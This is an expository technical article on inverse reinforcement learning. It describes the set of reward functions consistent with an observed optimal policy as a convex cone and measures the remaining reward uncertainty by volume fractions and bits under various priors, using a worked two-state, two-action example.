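# Measuring by volume how much reward uncertainty remains after observing optimal behaviour

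## Why does optimal behaviour leave the reward uncertain?

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent act, assumes that its actions serve some reward function (a number for each action in each situation), and tries to infer that function. Many reward functions fit the agent's behaviour, even when the observer knows the environment perfectly and sees a flawless agent's choice in every possible situation. The volume of the set of reward functions that fit is one way to measure how much the observer still doesn't know.

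### From reward to behaviour, and back

The standard setting is a finite Markov decision process with n states and m actions. At each step, the agent picks an action u in its current state s and moves to state s′ with transition probability P(s′ | s, u). A reward function R(s, u) assigns a number to every state-action pair, so it consists of nm numbers. A discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, multiplies a reward by γ for each step the agent has to wait for it.

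A policy π is a rule that fixes which action, or which distribution over actions, the agent takes in each state. Its value in a state is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect from there on:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀, u₀) + γR(s₁, u₁) + γ²R(s₂, u₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

The action value is what the agent can expect if it takes action u once and follows π afterwards:

Q^π(s, u) = R(s, u) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, u) V^π(s′), summing over the next states s′

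The advantage of action u in state s is A^π(s, u) = Q^π(s, u) − V^π(s). A policy is optimal when no action has a positive advantage in any state, so changing a single action cannot increase the expected return. The condition covers every state because a policy can earn the best possible return from its starting point and still act badly in states it never reaches, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

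Reinforcement learning finds an optimal policy π for a given reward R. The inverse problem is to recover R from π and the environment. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces this problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost by observing optimal control, and then to economists in the 1970s who wanted to infer utilities from observed choices. Stuart Russell brought the question into machine learning in 1998. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), one use he had in mind was modelling human and animal behaviour, which is hard to specify by hand.

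Russell had already noticed that the problem is ill-posed, meaning that it has no unique answer. Two years later Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal and called the set's large size "degeneracy". They chose the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. Much later work also picks a single reward, by various rules. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, still have to guard against a solver that returns the same reward for every state and action, a solution that is useless but satisfies all the constraints.

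### Two states, four rewards

The smallest example that shows all of this has two states and two actions. In state 1 the agent can stay for reward a or move to state 2 for reward b. In state 2 it can stay for reward c or move to state 1 for reward d. Nothing is random. The four deterministic policies are named for the action in state 1 followed by the action in state 2: stay-stay, move-move, stay-move and move-stay.

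Suppose γ = 0.5 and the true reward is a = 2, with b, c and d all 0. The agent should get to state 1 and stay there, which is the policy stay-move. This policy has a value of 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 in state 1 and 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 in state 2. Moving out of state 1 has an action value of 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, so its advantage is 1 − 4 = −3. Staying one step longer in state 2 also has an action value of 1, so its advantage is 1 − 2 = −1. Both advantages are negative, so stay-move is the only optimal policy.

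Now forget the reward and keep the policy. What else could a, b, c and d have been?

The rewards could all have been 1. Then every policy collects 1 at each step and is worth 2 from either state, so stay-move is optimal along with everything else. No number of observations can exclude this explanation, because an indifferent agent may do anything. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that an algorithm guaranteed to recognise indifferent agents must get some other agents wrong, since an indifferent agent can behave exactly like one with preferences.

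The true reward could also have been ten times as large. Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies every value and advantage by the same number, so none of them changes sign and the same actions remain optimal.

Potential shaping also changes the reward without changing which policies are optimal, though this is less obvious. It assigns each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from s to s′. (If the transition is random, the average of Φ(s′) is used.) Along any path the discounted additions nearly all cancel, because the first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on, leaving only −Φ(s₀). That amount depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy's value in a given state shifts equally and the advantages don't change. Adding a constant k to all rewards is the special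 case in which every state has the potential −k/(1 − γ).

In the stay-or-move example, giving state 1 a potential of 0 and state 2 a potential of 6 changes the rewards to a = 2, b = 3, c = −3 and d = −6. The advantages are again −3 and −1, and stay-move is again the only optimal policy, even though leaving state 1 now has a higher reward than staying and leaving state 2 has the lowest reward of all. A single entry in a reward table therefore means very little without the others.

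Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that potential shaping and positive scaling preserve optimal policies, and that any other change to the reward can alter them in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) restates this as a uniqueness claim, that potential shaping is the only additive change to the reward that preserves the set of optimal policies under arbitrary transition dynamics. Observing one agent in one environment constrains the reward less, and the largest remaining freedom is in the rewards the agent never collects. Under stay-move, these are b and c. Lowering b to −100 and c to −50 leaves the policy's value unchanged and makes the alternatives worse, so both can fall without limit. But b can't exceed 3, or the agent would leave state 1, and c can't exceed 1, or it would stop leaving state 2.

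| Change to the reward | a | b | c | d | Advantage of moving in state 1 | Advantage of staying in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| All rewards set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten times larger | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −30 | −10 |
| 1 added throughout | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Shaped, with Φ(2) = 6 | 2 | 3 | −3 | −6 | −3 | −1 |
| Untaken actions lowered | 2 | −100 | −50 | 0 | −103 | −51 |

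The rewards of the chosen actions constrain one another, because an action's value depends on the rewards that follow it. Cao and colleagues suggest in passing that, once the observer knows the unique best action in each state, any positive reward on those actions and zero on the rest will explain the behaviour. This holds for an agent that ignores the future, but it can fail for one that doesn't. Suppose the observed policy is to stay in state 1 and move from state 2, with γ = 0.5, a = 1, d = 10 and b = c = 0. Staying in state 1 forever is worth 2, but moving to state 2 and back once before staying is worth 5.5, so the optimal policy for these rewards is to move in both states. The exact set of rewards that make a policy optimal therefore takes some work to describe.

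### Which of these differences matter

Some of this ambiguity is what Amin and Singh call representational, meaning that two rewards represent the same incentives because they produce the same optimal policies in every environment. In their setting, where rewards depend only on the state, such rewards differ only by scaling and constant shifts. Amin and Singh remove both differences by rescaling rewards so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1, which makes (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) count as the same reward. They use the term experimental unidentifiability for real differences in incentives that the observed behaviour did not happen to reveal.

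Much of the uncertainty comes from the actions the agent doesn't take. With a = 2 and b = d = 0 as before, an agent with c = 0.9 and one with c = −1 both follow stay-move, so they can't be told apart however long we watch them. If the action "stay" is then blocked in state 1, the first agent settles in state 2, where it earns 0.9 a step. The second moves back and forth between the states and earns nothing, because staying in state 2 would lose it 1 a step. Anyone who had assumed the wrong value of c would predict the new behaviour incorrectly.

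Whether ambiguity does harm depends on what the reward is for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, say that an application tolerates the ambiguity of a data source if any two rewards that the data cannot separate give the same result in that application. Cao and colleagues consider a less tolerant application, predicting an agent's behaviour in a changed environment, and cite the economist Robert Lucas's warning that people's decision rules shift when policy shifts. Amin, Jiang and Singh base a learning problem on the failures that ambiguity can cause. A machine acts for a human across a sequence of tasks, and the aim is to minimise the number of tasks in which it surprises the human by acting worse than the human would have.

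### Why a yes or no is not enough

One response is to ask when the reward is identifiable, meaning that behaviour determines it up to differences that don't matter. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives necessary and sufficient conditions for this in deterministic environments with a maximum-entropy model of the agent, along with algorithms that test them. Identifiability is a good question when the answer can be yes. It is a poor one for an agent that is simply optimal, because a constant reward always fits, so the answer is no whether the observation excludes nearly every reward or hardly any.

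Suppose there is a single state in which the agent chooses among m actions. Before seeing the choice, the observer has no reason to favour any action over another and gives ties probability zero. The choice reveals that the chosen action has the highest reward, and the reward functions consistent with this hold 1/m of the prior probability, which is half for two actions and one hundredth for a hundred. The observer learns far more with a hundred actions, although the reward remains unidentified in both cases.

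There are several ways to compare or measure the uncertainty that remains. Skalse and colleagues compare data sources by asking whether one separates every pair of rewards that the other separates. This comparison doesn't measure how much uncertainty remains, and it can't rank two sources that each separate a pair the other misses. Skalse and Abate therefore add a diameter, the greatest distance between two rewards that fit the same data. They use purpose-built distances because with ordinary straight-line distance the diameter would never shrink. If every reward must lie between −1 and 1, then "all ones" and "all minus ones" both fit any optimal behaviour, and they are opposite corners of the cube of possible rewards. Even with purpose-built distances, the diameter depends only on the two most different candidates, not on how many others lie between them.

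Amin and Singh propose measuring the set of rewards consistent with the observed behaviour by its mass under a chosen measure. If that measure is a prior over rewards, the mass is the probability that a reward drawn from the prior would fit the observations. Under a uniform prior, it is the fraction of the prior's region, by volume, that the consistent rewards occupy. Some such measure has to be chosen because the consistent set is unbounded.

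### Two meanings of "policy class"

The volume depends on the observed policy and on the class of policies the observer has in mind. The phrase "class of policies the observer has in mind" can mean two things.

The inference depends on which policies the observer thinks the agent could have chosen. Suppose the agent in the stay-or-move example cannot tell its states apart, so it can only choose stay-stay or move-move. Under the reward a = 2, b = c = d = 0, it picks stay-stay, which is better from state 1 and no worse from state 2. An observer who believes all four policies were available will rule out the true reward, because stay-move would have done better under it. Freedman and colleagues studied such mistakes in 2020 as "choice set misspecification" and, according to Skalse and Abate, found that the results can be catastrophic.

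"Policy class" can also mean the kind of policy that the agent's decision process produces. An exactly optimal agent puts all its probability on best actions. Many algorithms instead assume a noisy agent that takes every action with some probability and better actions more often, and such a policy gives different information about the reward. An assumption about how the agent chooses is usually called a behavioural model, so "policy class" can be reserved for the set of policies available to the agent. The literature sometimes mixes the two. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) lists choosing the best policy that satisfies certain constraints as one behavioural model among others, although such constraints restrict which policies are available. The distinction matters because an observer can correctly model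 how the agent chooses but be wrong about which policies it could choose from.

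## Which rewards make a given policy optimal?

Suppose the observer knows the environment and sees which action a deterministic policy π takes in every state, but doesn't know the reward. Optimality is a condition on advantages, which depend on unknown values. But the rewards determine these values, so the observer can eliminate them and write the optimality conditions in terms of the rewards alone.

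### The Ng and Russell inequalities

The Bellman equation for π equates the value of a state with the reward of the chosen action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads:

V^π(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V^π(s′), summing over the next states s′

There is one such equation per state, so there are n linear equations for n unknown values. Write R_π for the list of rewards that π collects, one per state, and P_π for the n × n matrix of transition probabilities under π. The equations become V^π = R_π + γP_πV^π, and their solution is

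V^π = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ R_π

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists, because it equals the sum I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, whose terms shrink by a factor of γ each time. Its entry in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s and follows π.

Now take any action u, and let R_u and P_u be its rewards and transition probabilities in each state. Its action values are R_u + γP_uV^π, and π is optimal if these never exceed V^π. Substituting the solution for V^π gives

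R_u + γP_u(I − γP_π)⁻¹R_π ≤ (I − γP_π)⁻¹R_π, in every state and for every action u

The observer knows everything here except the rewards, which appear only in weighted sums.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell considered rewards that depend on the state alone. R_u and R_π are then the same list R, the immediate reward cancels, and what remains is the form in which Amin and Singh restate the theorem:

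(P_π − P_u)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

That is, the next state must be worth at least as much, on average, after the chosen action as after u.

These conditions cover only one change of action at a time, after which the agent goes back to following π. They are still enough to make π optimal, because the return of any other policy minus the return of π equals the expected discounted sum of the advantages, measured under π, of the actions the other policy takes. If no advantage is positive, the sum can't be positive either.

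In each state, the inequality for the chosen action holds trivially, which leaves m − 1 inequalities per state and n(m − 1) in total. None of them has a constant term, so multiplying a consistent reward by a positive number or adding two consistent rewards gives another consistent reward. The consistent rewards therefore form a convex cone. Its faces are flat because the boundary of each inequality is a hyperplane, on which an untaken action is exactly as good as the chosen one.

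### The inequalities for all four policies

In the stay-or-move example, staying in state 1 earns a, leaving it earns b, staying in state 2 earns c and leaving it earns d. Under the policy stay-move, the Bellman equations give V(1) = a/(1 − γ) and V(2) = d + γV(1). Moving out of state 1 has the advantage b + γV(2) − V(1), which simplifies to b + γd − (1 + γ)a. Staying in state 2 has the advantage c + γV(2) − V(2), which simplifies to c − γa − (1 − γ)d. The policy is optimal when neither advantage is positive. With γ = 0.5, the conditions become 2b + d ≤ 3a and 2c ≤ a + d. Setting a = 2 and d = 0 gives the same limits as before, b ≤ 3 and c ≤ 1.

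The same steps for the other three policies fill in the table.

| Policy | Condition from state 1 | Condition from state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| stay-stay | b + c ≤ 2a | a + d ≤ 2c |
| stay-move | 2b + d ≤ 3a | 2c ≤ a + d |
| move-stay | 2a ≤ b + c | b + 2d ≤ 3c |
| move-move | 3a ≤ 2b + d | 3c ≤ b + 2d |

Every inequality appears twice, once in each direction. Stay-move and move-move, for example, share the boundary 2b + d = 3a because they differ only in the agent's action in state 1. The condition from state 1 depends on the action in state 2, since a is compared with b and c if the agent would stay in state 2, and with b and d if it would move straight back.

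### Any values, and any losses from deviating

The inequalities make it easy to check a candidate reward but not to see what the whole set looks like. For that it helps to take the definition of the advantage, A(s, u) = R(s, u) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, u)V(s′) − V(s), and solve it for the reward:

R(s, u) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, u)V(s′) + A(s, u)

*Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) proved that this formula generates exactly the feasible set. V can be any list of n numbers. A must be zero on the chosen actions and can be zero or any negative number on the others.

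The first direction holds because every consistent reward has a value function and an advantage function, and optimality gives the advantages these signs. For the converse, suppose R is computed from any V and any permitted A. A is zero on the actions π chooses, so V satisfies the Bellman equation for π. That equation has only one solution, so V is the value function of π under R, and A is its advantage function. No advantage is positive, so π is optimal. Lazzati and Metelli add that V and A are then also the optimal value and advantage functions.

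For the original reward in the stay-or-move example (a = 2, the rest 0), V is (4, 2) and the two free advantages are −3 and −1. We can also use the formula to construct a new reward. Let state 1 have value 0 and state 2 have value 10, and let each deviation from stay-move have an advantage of −1. The formula gives a = 0, b = −6, c = 4 and d = 10. With these rewards, an optimal agent in state 1 stays there and receives 0, because moving to state 2 gives −6 and the reward of 10 for leaving state 2 comes a step later, when it is worth only 5.

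The part of the reward built from V is potential shaping with potential Φ = −V. Metelli and colleagues point out that this part depends on the environment but not on the policy, while A depends on the policy but not on the environment.

### The shape of the cone

The formula has n free numbers in V and n(m − 1) in A, which makes nm in total, as many as there are rewards. Each consistent reward comes from exactly one choice of V and A. So the feasible set of a deterministic policy has the full dimension of reward space and a genuine nm-dimensional volume, infinite until someone bounds it. In its interior all the free advantages are strictly negative and π is the only optimal policy. (If a policy randomises between actions, the advantages of all the actions it plays must be zero, and each extra one costs the set a dimension.)

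The entries of V can be positive or negative, so the cone contains whole lines, which together form an n-dimensional subspace of shaping directions. Rewards in this subspace make all advantages zero and all policies equally good. The cone of every policy in the environment contains this same subspace.

The numbers in A can only go down. If V were fixed at zero, they would form an orthant, the higher-dimensional version of a quadrant, with one edge for each untaken action. Moving along an edge lowers only that action's reward. The full cone is this orthant extended in all the shaping directions, and it has n(m − 1) faces, one for each untaken action. The shaping directions aren't generally at right angles to the orthant, so the cone is skewed. The faces of the stay-move cone meet at about 103°, not 90°.

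In the stay-or-move example, the shaping subspace takes up two of the four dimensions, so the part that matters for behaviour fits on a sheet of paper. Let p = b + d/2 − 3a/2 and q = c − a/2 − d/2. These are the advantages, under stay-move, of moving in state 1 and staying in state 2. Shaping changes neither of them, so every reward becomes a point (p, q), and the conditions in the table become wedges around the origin:

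| Policy | Its wedge in the (p, q) plane |
|---|---|
| stay-move | p ≤ 0 and q ≤ 0 |
| stay-stay | q ≥ 0 and p + q ≤ 0 |
| move-stay | p + q ≥ 0 and p ≤ 3q |
| move-move | p ≥ 0 and 3q ≤ p |

The original reward is at (−3, −1), as is its shaped version with b = 3, c = −3 and d = −6. The constant reward is at the origin, where all four wedges meet. The wedges fill the plane and overlap only along their edges. Their angles in the plot are a poor guide to their size, because p and q are stay-move's own advantages, which makes its wedge a quadrant. Move-stay is the same policy with the states renamed, but its wedge looks wider.

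### The view from the policies

The reason the wedges fit together is easier to see in the space of policies. The occupancy measure μ(s, u) of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits state s and takes action u there, scaled by 1 − γ so that the frequencies add to 1. The expected return, scaled by the same factor, is then the sum of R(s, u)μ(s, u) over all states and actions. This sum is linear in each of R and μ, but not in the policy's action probabilities.

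*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) builds its analysis on this fact. A list of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy if, in every state, the total frequency of leaving equals the frequency of starting there plus the discounted frequency of arriving. These conditions are linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a body with flat sides. If the agent has some chance of starting in each state, the corners of this polytope are exactly the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies.

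Suppose the agent in the stay-or-move example starts in either state with equal probability. In the order a, b, c, d, the four corners are

- stay-stay: (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0)
- stay-move: (3/4, 0, 0, 1/4)
- move-stay: (0, 1/4, 3/4, 0)
- move-move: (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2)

The occupancy measures μ of the deterministic policies are the corners of a flat quadrilateral in four-dimensional space. A reward is a direction in that space, and the optimal policy is the corner that lies farthest in that direction. A given corner is therefore optimal for the rewards whose inner product with its μ is at least as large as with any other point in the quadrilateral. This set of rewards is called the normal cone at the corner, and it is the same as the feasible set, as both Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, and Kim and colleagues, observe.

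Comparing stay-move with stay-stay gives 3a/4 + d/4 ≥ a/2 + c/2, which simplifies to the familiar 2c ≤ a + d. Comparing it with move-move gives 2b + d ≤ 3a. Comparing it with move-stay, at the opposite corner, gives b + 3c ≤ 3a + d. This last condition is redundant because it is half of the condition from state 1 plus one and a half times the condition from state 2. In general, the edges at a corner lead to the policies that differ from it in a single state, and only the comparisons with those policies are needed.

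Every linear function on a polytope attains its maximum at some corner, so every reward belongs to the cone of at least one deterministic policy. Two cones overlap only at rewards for which both policies are optimal, and these lie on the cones' faces, which have no volume. The mⁿ cones therefore tile reward space. In any region of rewards we measure, the policies' shares of the volume add up to 1, so if observing one policy leaves less uncertainty than average, observing another must leave more.

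Finding the best occupancy measure for a given reward is a linear program, and Kim and colleagues use its dual to describe the feasible set. A reward R is consistent with an observed μ if there are numbers v(s) that meet two conditions. First, v(s) ≥ R(s, u) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, u)v(s′) for every state and action. Second, the average of v over starting states, times 1 − γ, equals the scaled return of μ. If v is read as the value function V, the gap in each inequality is the negative of the advantage, so these conditions restate the value-and-advantage formula. A standard solver can use them to test any candidate reward.

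### States the agent never visits

So far the observer has seen what the agent would do in every state. Now suppose the agent always starts in state 1 and stays there. The observer never sees what it would do in state 2.

An observer who requires the behaviour to be optimal only from the start state accepts more rewards. Staying in state 1 forever is worth 2a, moving to state 2 and staying there is worth b + c, and moving back and forth is worth (4b + 2d)/3. Staying in state 1 is therefore optimal when b + c ≤ 2a and 2b + d ≤ 3a. In the (p, q) plane, this region is the union of the stay-stay and stay-move wedges. In the space of policies, stay-stay and stay-move are now the same corner, (1, 0, 0, 0), so the quadrilateral becomes a triangle.

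Some limits on the unseen state's rewards remain. With a = 2 and b = d = 0, the upper limit on c rises from 1 to 4, because if c were any higher, the agent would have left state 1. But the lower limit on d disappears. When the observer knew that the agent would leave state 2, d had to be at least −2 (with a = 2 and c = 0). Now the agent may be avoiding state 2 because the reward for leaving it is very low.

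Amin and Singh define the set for an observed trajectory similarly. A reward is consistent if *some* way of completing the policy in the unvisited states satisfies all the inequalities. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024), which studies tasks with a fixed number of steps, arrives at a condition that sounds stricter. The observed actions must be at least as good as the alternatives for *every* completion, but only in the visited states. The two conditions agree in the example. Completing the policy with "stay" in state 2 and checking only state 1 gives b + c ≤ 2a, and completing it with "move" gives 2b + d ≤ 3a.

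Lazzati and colleagues argue that optimality in unreached states is unnecessary if the goal is to train a new agent that earns the highest return from the same starting point. It is also impossible to enforce with a fixed dataset that doesn't cover those states. The argument is weaker if the new agent may start elsewhere. For example, a reward with a = 2, c = 1.5 and b = d = 0 explains the behaviour seen from state 1, but an agent trained on it would stay in state 2 if placed there, whereas a stay-move agent would leave.

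Even the more permissive set depends on where the untaken actions lead. If the observer also has to learn this from data, and some actions never appear in the data, no number of samples will determine the set. Lazzati and colleagues instead propose estimating the largest learnable set inside the true set and the smallest learnable set that contains it.

### Rewards built from features

Specifying a separate reward for each state and action is rarely practical. A common alternative is to describe each state-action pair by k features φ(s, u), such as the distance to a goal or whether the agent is standing in lava, and to assume that R(s, u) = w · φ(s, u) for some unknown weights w. The observer then has to infer only the k weights.

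Values become linear in the weights. Let μ(s, u) now stand for the feature counts, the expected discounted sum of features after taking u in s and following π from then on. The action value is w · μ(s, u), and π is optimal if

w · (μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, u)) ≥ 0, for every state s and action u

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls the set of such weights the behavioural equivalence class of π, a term it takes from Brown and Niekum (2019). The name is slightly misleading because, although all weights in the class make π optimal, some may make other policies optimal too, and the class always includes w = 0. Amin and Singh use "behaviorally equivalent" in a much stronger sense, for rewards whose differences are only representational. Larian and colleagues also note that optimal demonstrations determine the whole class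 if the policy visits every state.

Restricting rewards to those the features can express means intersecting the full cone with the subspace of such rewards, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show for restricted reward classes in general. The resulting slice is still a convex cone with flat faces, but it can lose the full cone's other properties. If the features can't express any shaping direction, the slice contains no lines and comes to a point at zero. Many of the n(m − 1) inequalities may become redundant, and the slice may be too thin to have any volume.

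All but the first of these effects appear in the stay-or-move example if the reward depends only on the state, so that a = b = x and c = d = y. (The slice still contains a line, because adding a constant to both rewards is a shaping direction.) For stay-move, the feature counts are (2, 0) after staying in state 1 and (1.5, 0.5) after moving, which gives the condition x ≥ y. State 2 gives the same condition, so one inequality is redundant and the class is a half-plane. Move-stay is optimal on the other half-plane, y ≥ x. Stay-stay and move-move are optimal only on the line x = y, which has no area, whereas all four policies had cones of full dimension when each action had its own reward. An observer who sees stay-stay must therefore conclude that the two states are equally good or that the features are wrong.

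## How can an unbounded set of rewards be given a finite size?

The feasible set of every deterministic policy is a cone with infinite volume. To compare the sizes of these cones, the observer has to restrict them to a bounded region or weight the rewards so that their total weight is finite.

Treating all rewards as equally likely does not avoid the choice, because this flat prior has infinite total weight. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) suggests it for observers who don't want to specify a largest possible reward, but Lazzati and Metelli reject it because averages over the feasible set then diverge. Taking a bounded region and letting it grow doesn't avoid the choice either. A cone looks the same at every scale, so it fills the same fraction of a large cube as of a small one, and the same is true of balls. The result therefore still depends on the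 shape chosen for the region.

### Cube, ball, Gaussian and simplex

For an observer who knows nothing about the rewards, Ramachandran and Amir recommend a uniform prior on the cube in which every reward lies between −R_max and R_max. They appeal to the principle of maximum entropy, which in this case favours independent, identically distributed rewards. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses rewards between 0 and 1 as its maximum-entropy example. For an optimal agent, this gives the same fractions as a cube from −1 to 1, because halving every reward in the larger cube and adding 1/2 produces the smaller cube without changing which policies are optimal.

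Lazzati and Metelli work out one such volume by hand. In their environment, the agent can stay in state 1 or move to state 2, where it has two actions and both keep it there. As γ approaches 1, staying in state 1 and taking the first action in state 2 is optimal if the reward for staying is at least that of the first action, which is at least that of the second. The reward for moving does not matter in this limit because the agent collects it only once. The rewards that satisfy this condition occupy a volume of 8/3 in a cube of volume 16. This fraction is 1/6 because three independent draws are equally likely to fall in any of six orders. Any prior that treats the three rewards alike and gives ties probability zero would also give 1/6. The choice of prior does matter for most feasible sets, because they depend on weighted sums of rewards and not just on their order.

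A ball contains all rewards up to a certain length, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) defines "reward ambiguity" for rewards built from features as the volume of the feasible weights. Larian and colleagues keep this volume finite by allowing only weight vectors of length at most 1. The raw volume is hard to interpret because the volume of the unit ball changes with dimension, from about 3.14 in two dimensions to 0.026 in twenty. Dividing by the ball's volume removes this effect and gives the volume fraction.

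A Gaussian prior has no boundary, but if it is isotropic (all rewards are independent, with mean zero and the same spread) it gives every cone the same fraction as the ball. To see why, write each reward vector as a length r times a direction. Both priors depend only on r, and whether a reward belongs to a cone depends only on its direction. In N dimensions, the weight of a cone C under a density f(r) is therefore

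∫ f(r) r^(N−1) dr × (area of C on the unit sphere)

The integral over r is the same for C as for the whole space, so it cancels in the fraction. This leaves the share of the sphere's surface that lies in C, called the normalised solid angle. Fitisone and Zhou (2023), in *Solid angle measure of polyhedral cones*, state this equivalence for any weighting that rotations leave unchanged. *Intrinsic Volumes of Polyhedral Cones* (2015) defines the solid angle as the cone's Gaussian volume.

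Fitisone and Zhou also prove that if a cone contains whole lines, its solid angle equals that of its cross-section perpendicular to those lines. The feasible sets in the stay-or-move example contain a plane of shaping directions, so each cross-section is a flat wedge. The stay-move wedge has an angle of about 103°, which is 28.5% of a full turn, so a reward drawn from the ball or from an isotropic Gaussian makes stay-move optimal 28.5% of the time.

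Rewards can be restricted to a simplex, which contains the rewards that are non-negative and add up to 1. This doesn't exclude any incentives, because adding a constant to make all the rewards positive and then dividing by their sum leaves the incentives unchanged. But it changes how much weight different incentives get. A uniform draw from a simplex is equivalent to drawing each reward from the same exponential distribution and dividing by the total. The division can't move a reward out of a cone. Exponential draws are mostly small, with an occasional large one.

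This makes stay-stay optimal less often, because it is optimal only if the rewards for staying are good in both states. In the extreme case of one positive reward and three zeros, the agent goes to the state where it can collect the positive reward and either stays there or moves back and forth, depending on which action earns it. Stay-stay is then never optimal and move-move is optimal half the time. The simplex shifts the fractions part of the way toward this extreme, as the table shows for γ = 0.5.

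| Policy | Wedge | Fraction of ball | Bits | Fraction of simplex | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay-stay | 48° | 13.4% | 2.90 | 8.3% | 3.58 |
| stay-move | 103° | 28.5% | 1.81 | 28.3% | 1.82 |
| move-stay | 103° | 28.5% | 1.81 | 28.3% | 1.82 |
| move-move | 107° | 29.6% | 1.76 | 35.0% | 1.51 |

Which prior is reasonable depends on what the observer knows. A cube suits an observer who knows the limits on each reward, but it extends further towards its corners than along its axes, so it favours rewards of similar magnitude. A ball favours no direction, but its entries aren't independent, since a large reward leaves less room for the others. The isotropic Gaussian has independent entries and favours no direction. The cube and ball often give similar fractions, but at some discount factors the choice between them changes which of two policies leaves more reward uncertainty. Ramachandran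 and Amir prefer a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when most states have negligible rewards. For planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones, they suggest a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range.

### The fraction is a probability

With any of these priors, the volume fraction of a policy is the probability that a randomly drawn reward makes it optimal. Lazzati and Metelli interpret the volume in the cube as the unnormalised probability that an optimal expert will demonstrate the policy. Turner and colleagues define a similar "optimality probability" for a single action, the probability that at least one optimal policy takes it. They use it to predict the behaviour of an agent whose reward is unknown, rather than to infer the reward from behaviour as in inverse reinforcement learning.

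The fraction is therefore both the probability that the observer assigned to this policy before the observation and the share of the prior that remains afterwards. Observations that the observer least expected narrow down the reward most.

### From fractions to bits

If a policy has volume fraction f, observing it provides −log₂ f bits of information about the reward. A fraction of one half gives 1 bit, and each further halving adds another. By Bayes' rule, the observation reduces the probability density to zero outside the cone and multiplies it by 1/f inside. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far a belief has moved, averages the logarithm of the ratio of new to old density under the new belief. This ratio is 1/f everywhere in the cone, so the average is log₂(1/f), which equals −log₂ f.

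How much should an observer expect to learn before seeing the policy? Let fᵢ be the fraction of policy i, and suppose that ties have probability zero. The fractions then add up to 1 and each fᵢ is the probability of seeing policy i, so the expected information is

Σ fᵢ log₂(1/fᵢ)

This is the entropy H of the optimal policy. It is also the mutual information between the reward and the policy, which is the policy's entropy minus the entropy that remains once the reward is known. Without ties, the reward determines the policy, so the remaining entropy is zero.

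With n states and m actions there are mⁿ deterministic policies, and the entropy can't exceed log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m. To prove this, subtract the bound from the entropy, counting only policies with positive fractions:

H − n log₂ m = Σ fᵢ log₂(1/(mⁿfᵢ)) ≤ log₂ Σ fᵢ/(mⁿfᵢ) ≤ log₂ 1 = 0

The first inequality holds because the logarithm is concave, so an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average. The second holds because each policy contributes 1/mⁿ to the last sum and there are at most mⁿ of them. Equality requires every policy to have the same positive fraction, so each fraction must be 1/mⁿ.

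In the stay-or-move example, the bound is 2 bits, and the average is 1.94 bits with the ball and 1.86 with the simplex. Individual observations can exceed the bound, as stay-stay does at 2.90 bits, but only if others fall below it. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) obtains exactly n log m when the unknown is the environment's transition probabilities instead of the reward, because the policies then have equal volumes.

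The first step of the argument fails when actions are tied. Suppose that rewards depend only on the state and that two buttons do exactly the same thing. Every reward then makes the buttons equally good, so the agent's choice between them gives no information about the reward, however unpredictable that choice is. The mutual information is therefore smaller than the entropy of the policy by the amount of randomness in how the agent breaks ties.

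### What else changes the number

The fraction can change even if the behaviour and the environment stay the same. Suppose the observer uses a Gaussian prior but lets b, the reward for leaving state 1, vary ten times as widely as the other rewards, perhaps because someone recorded b in different units. The fraction for move-move rises from 29.6% to 44.4%, and the fraction for move-stay falls from 28.5% to 7.5%, so observing move-stay gives 3.7 bits instead of 1.8. The fractions change because the agent usually leaves state 1 only if b is positive, and a large positive b also makes it worth returning from state 2 to collect b again.

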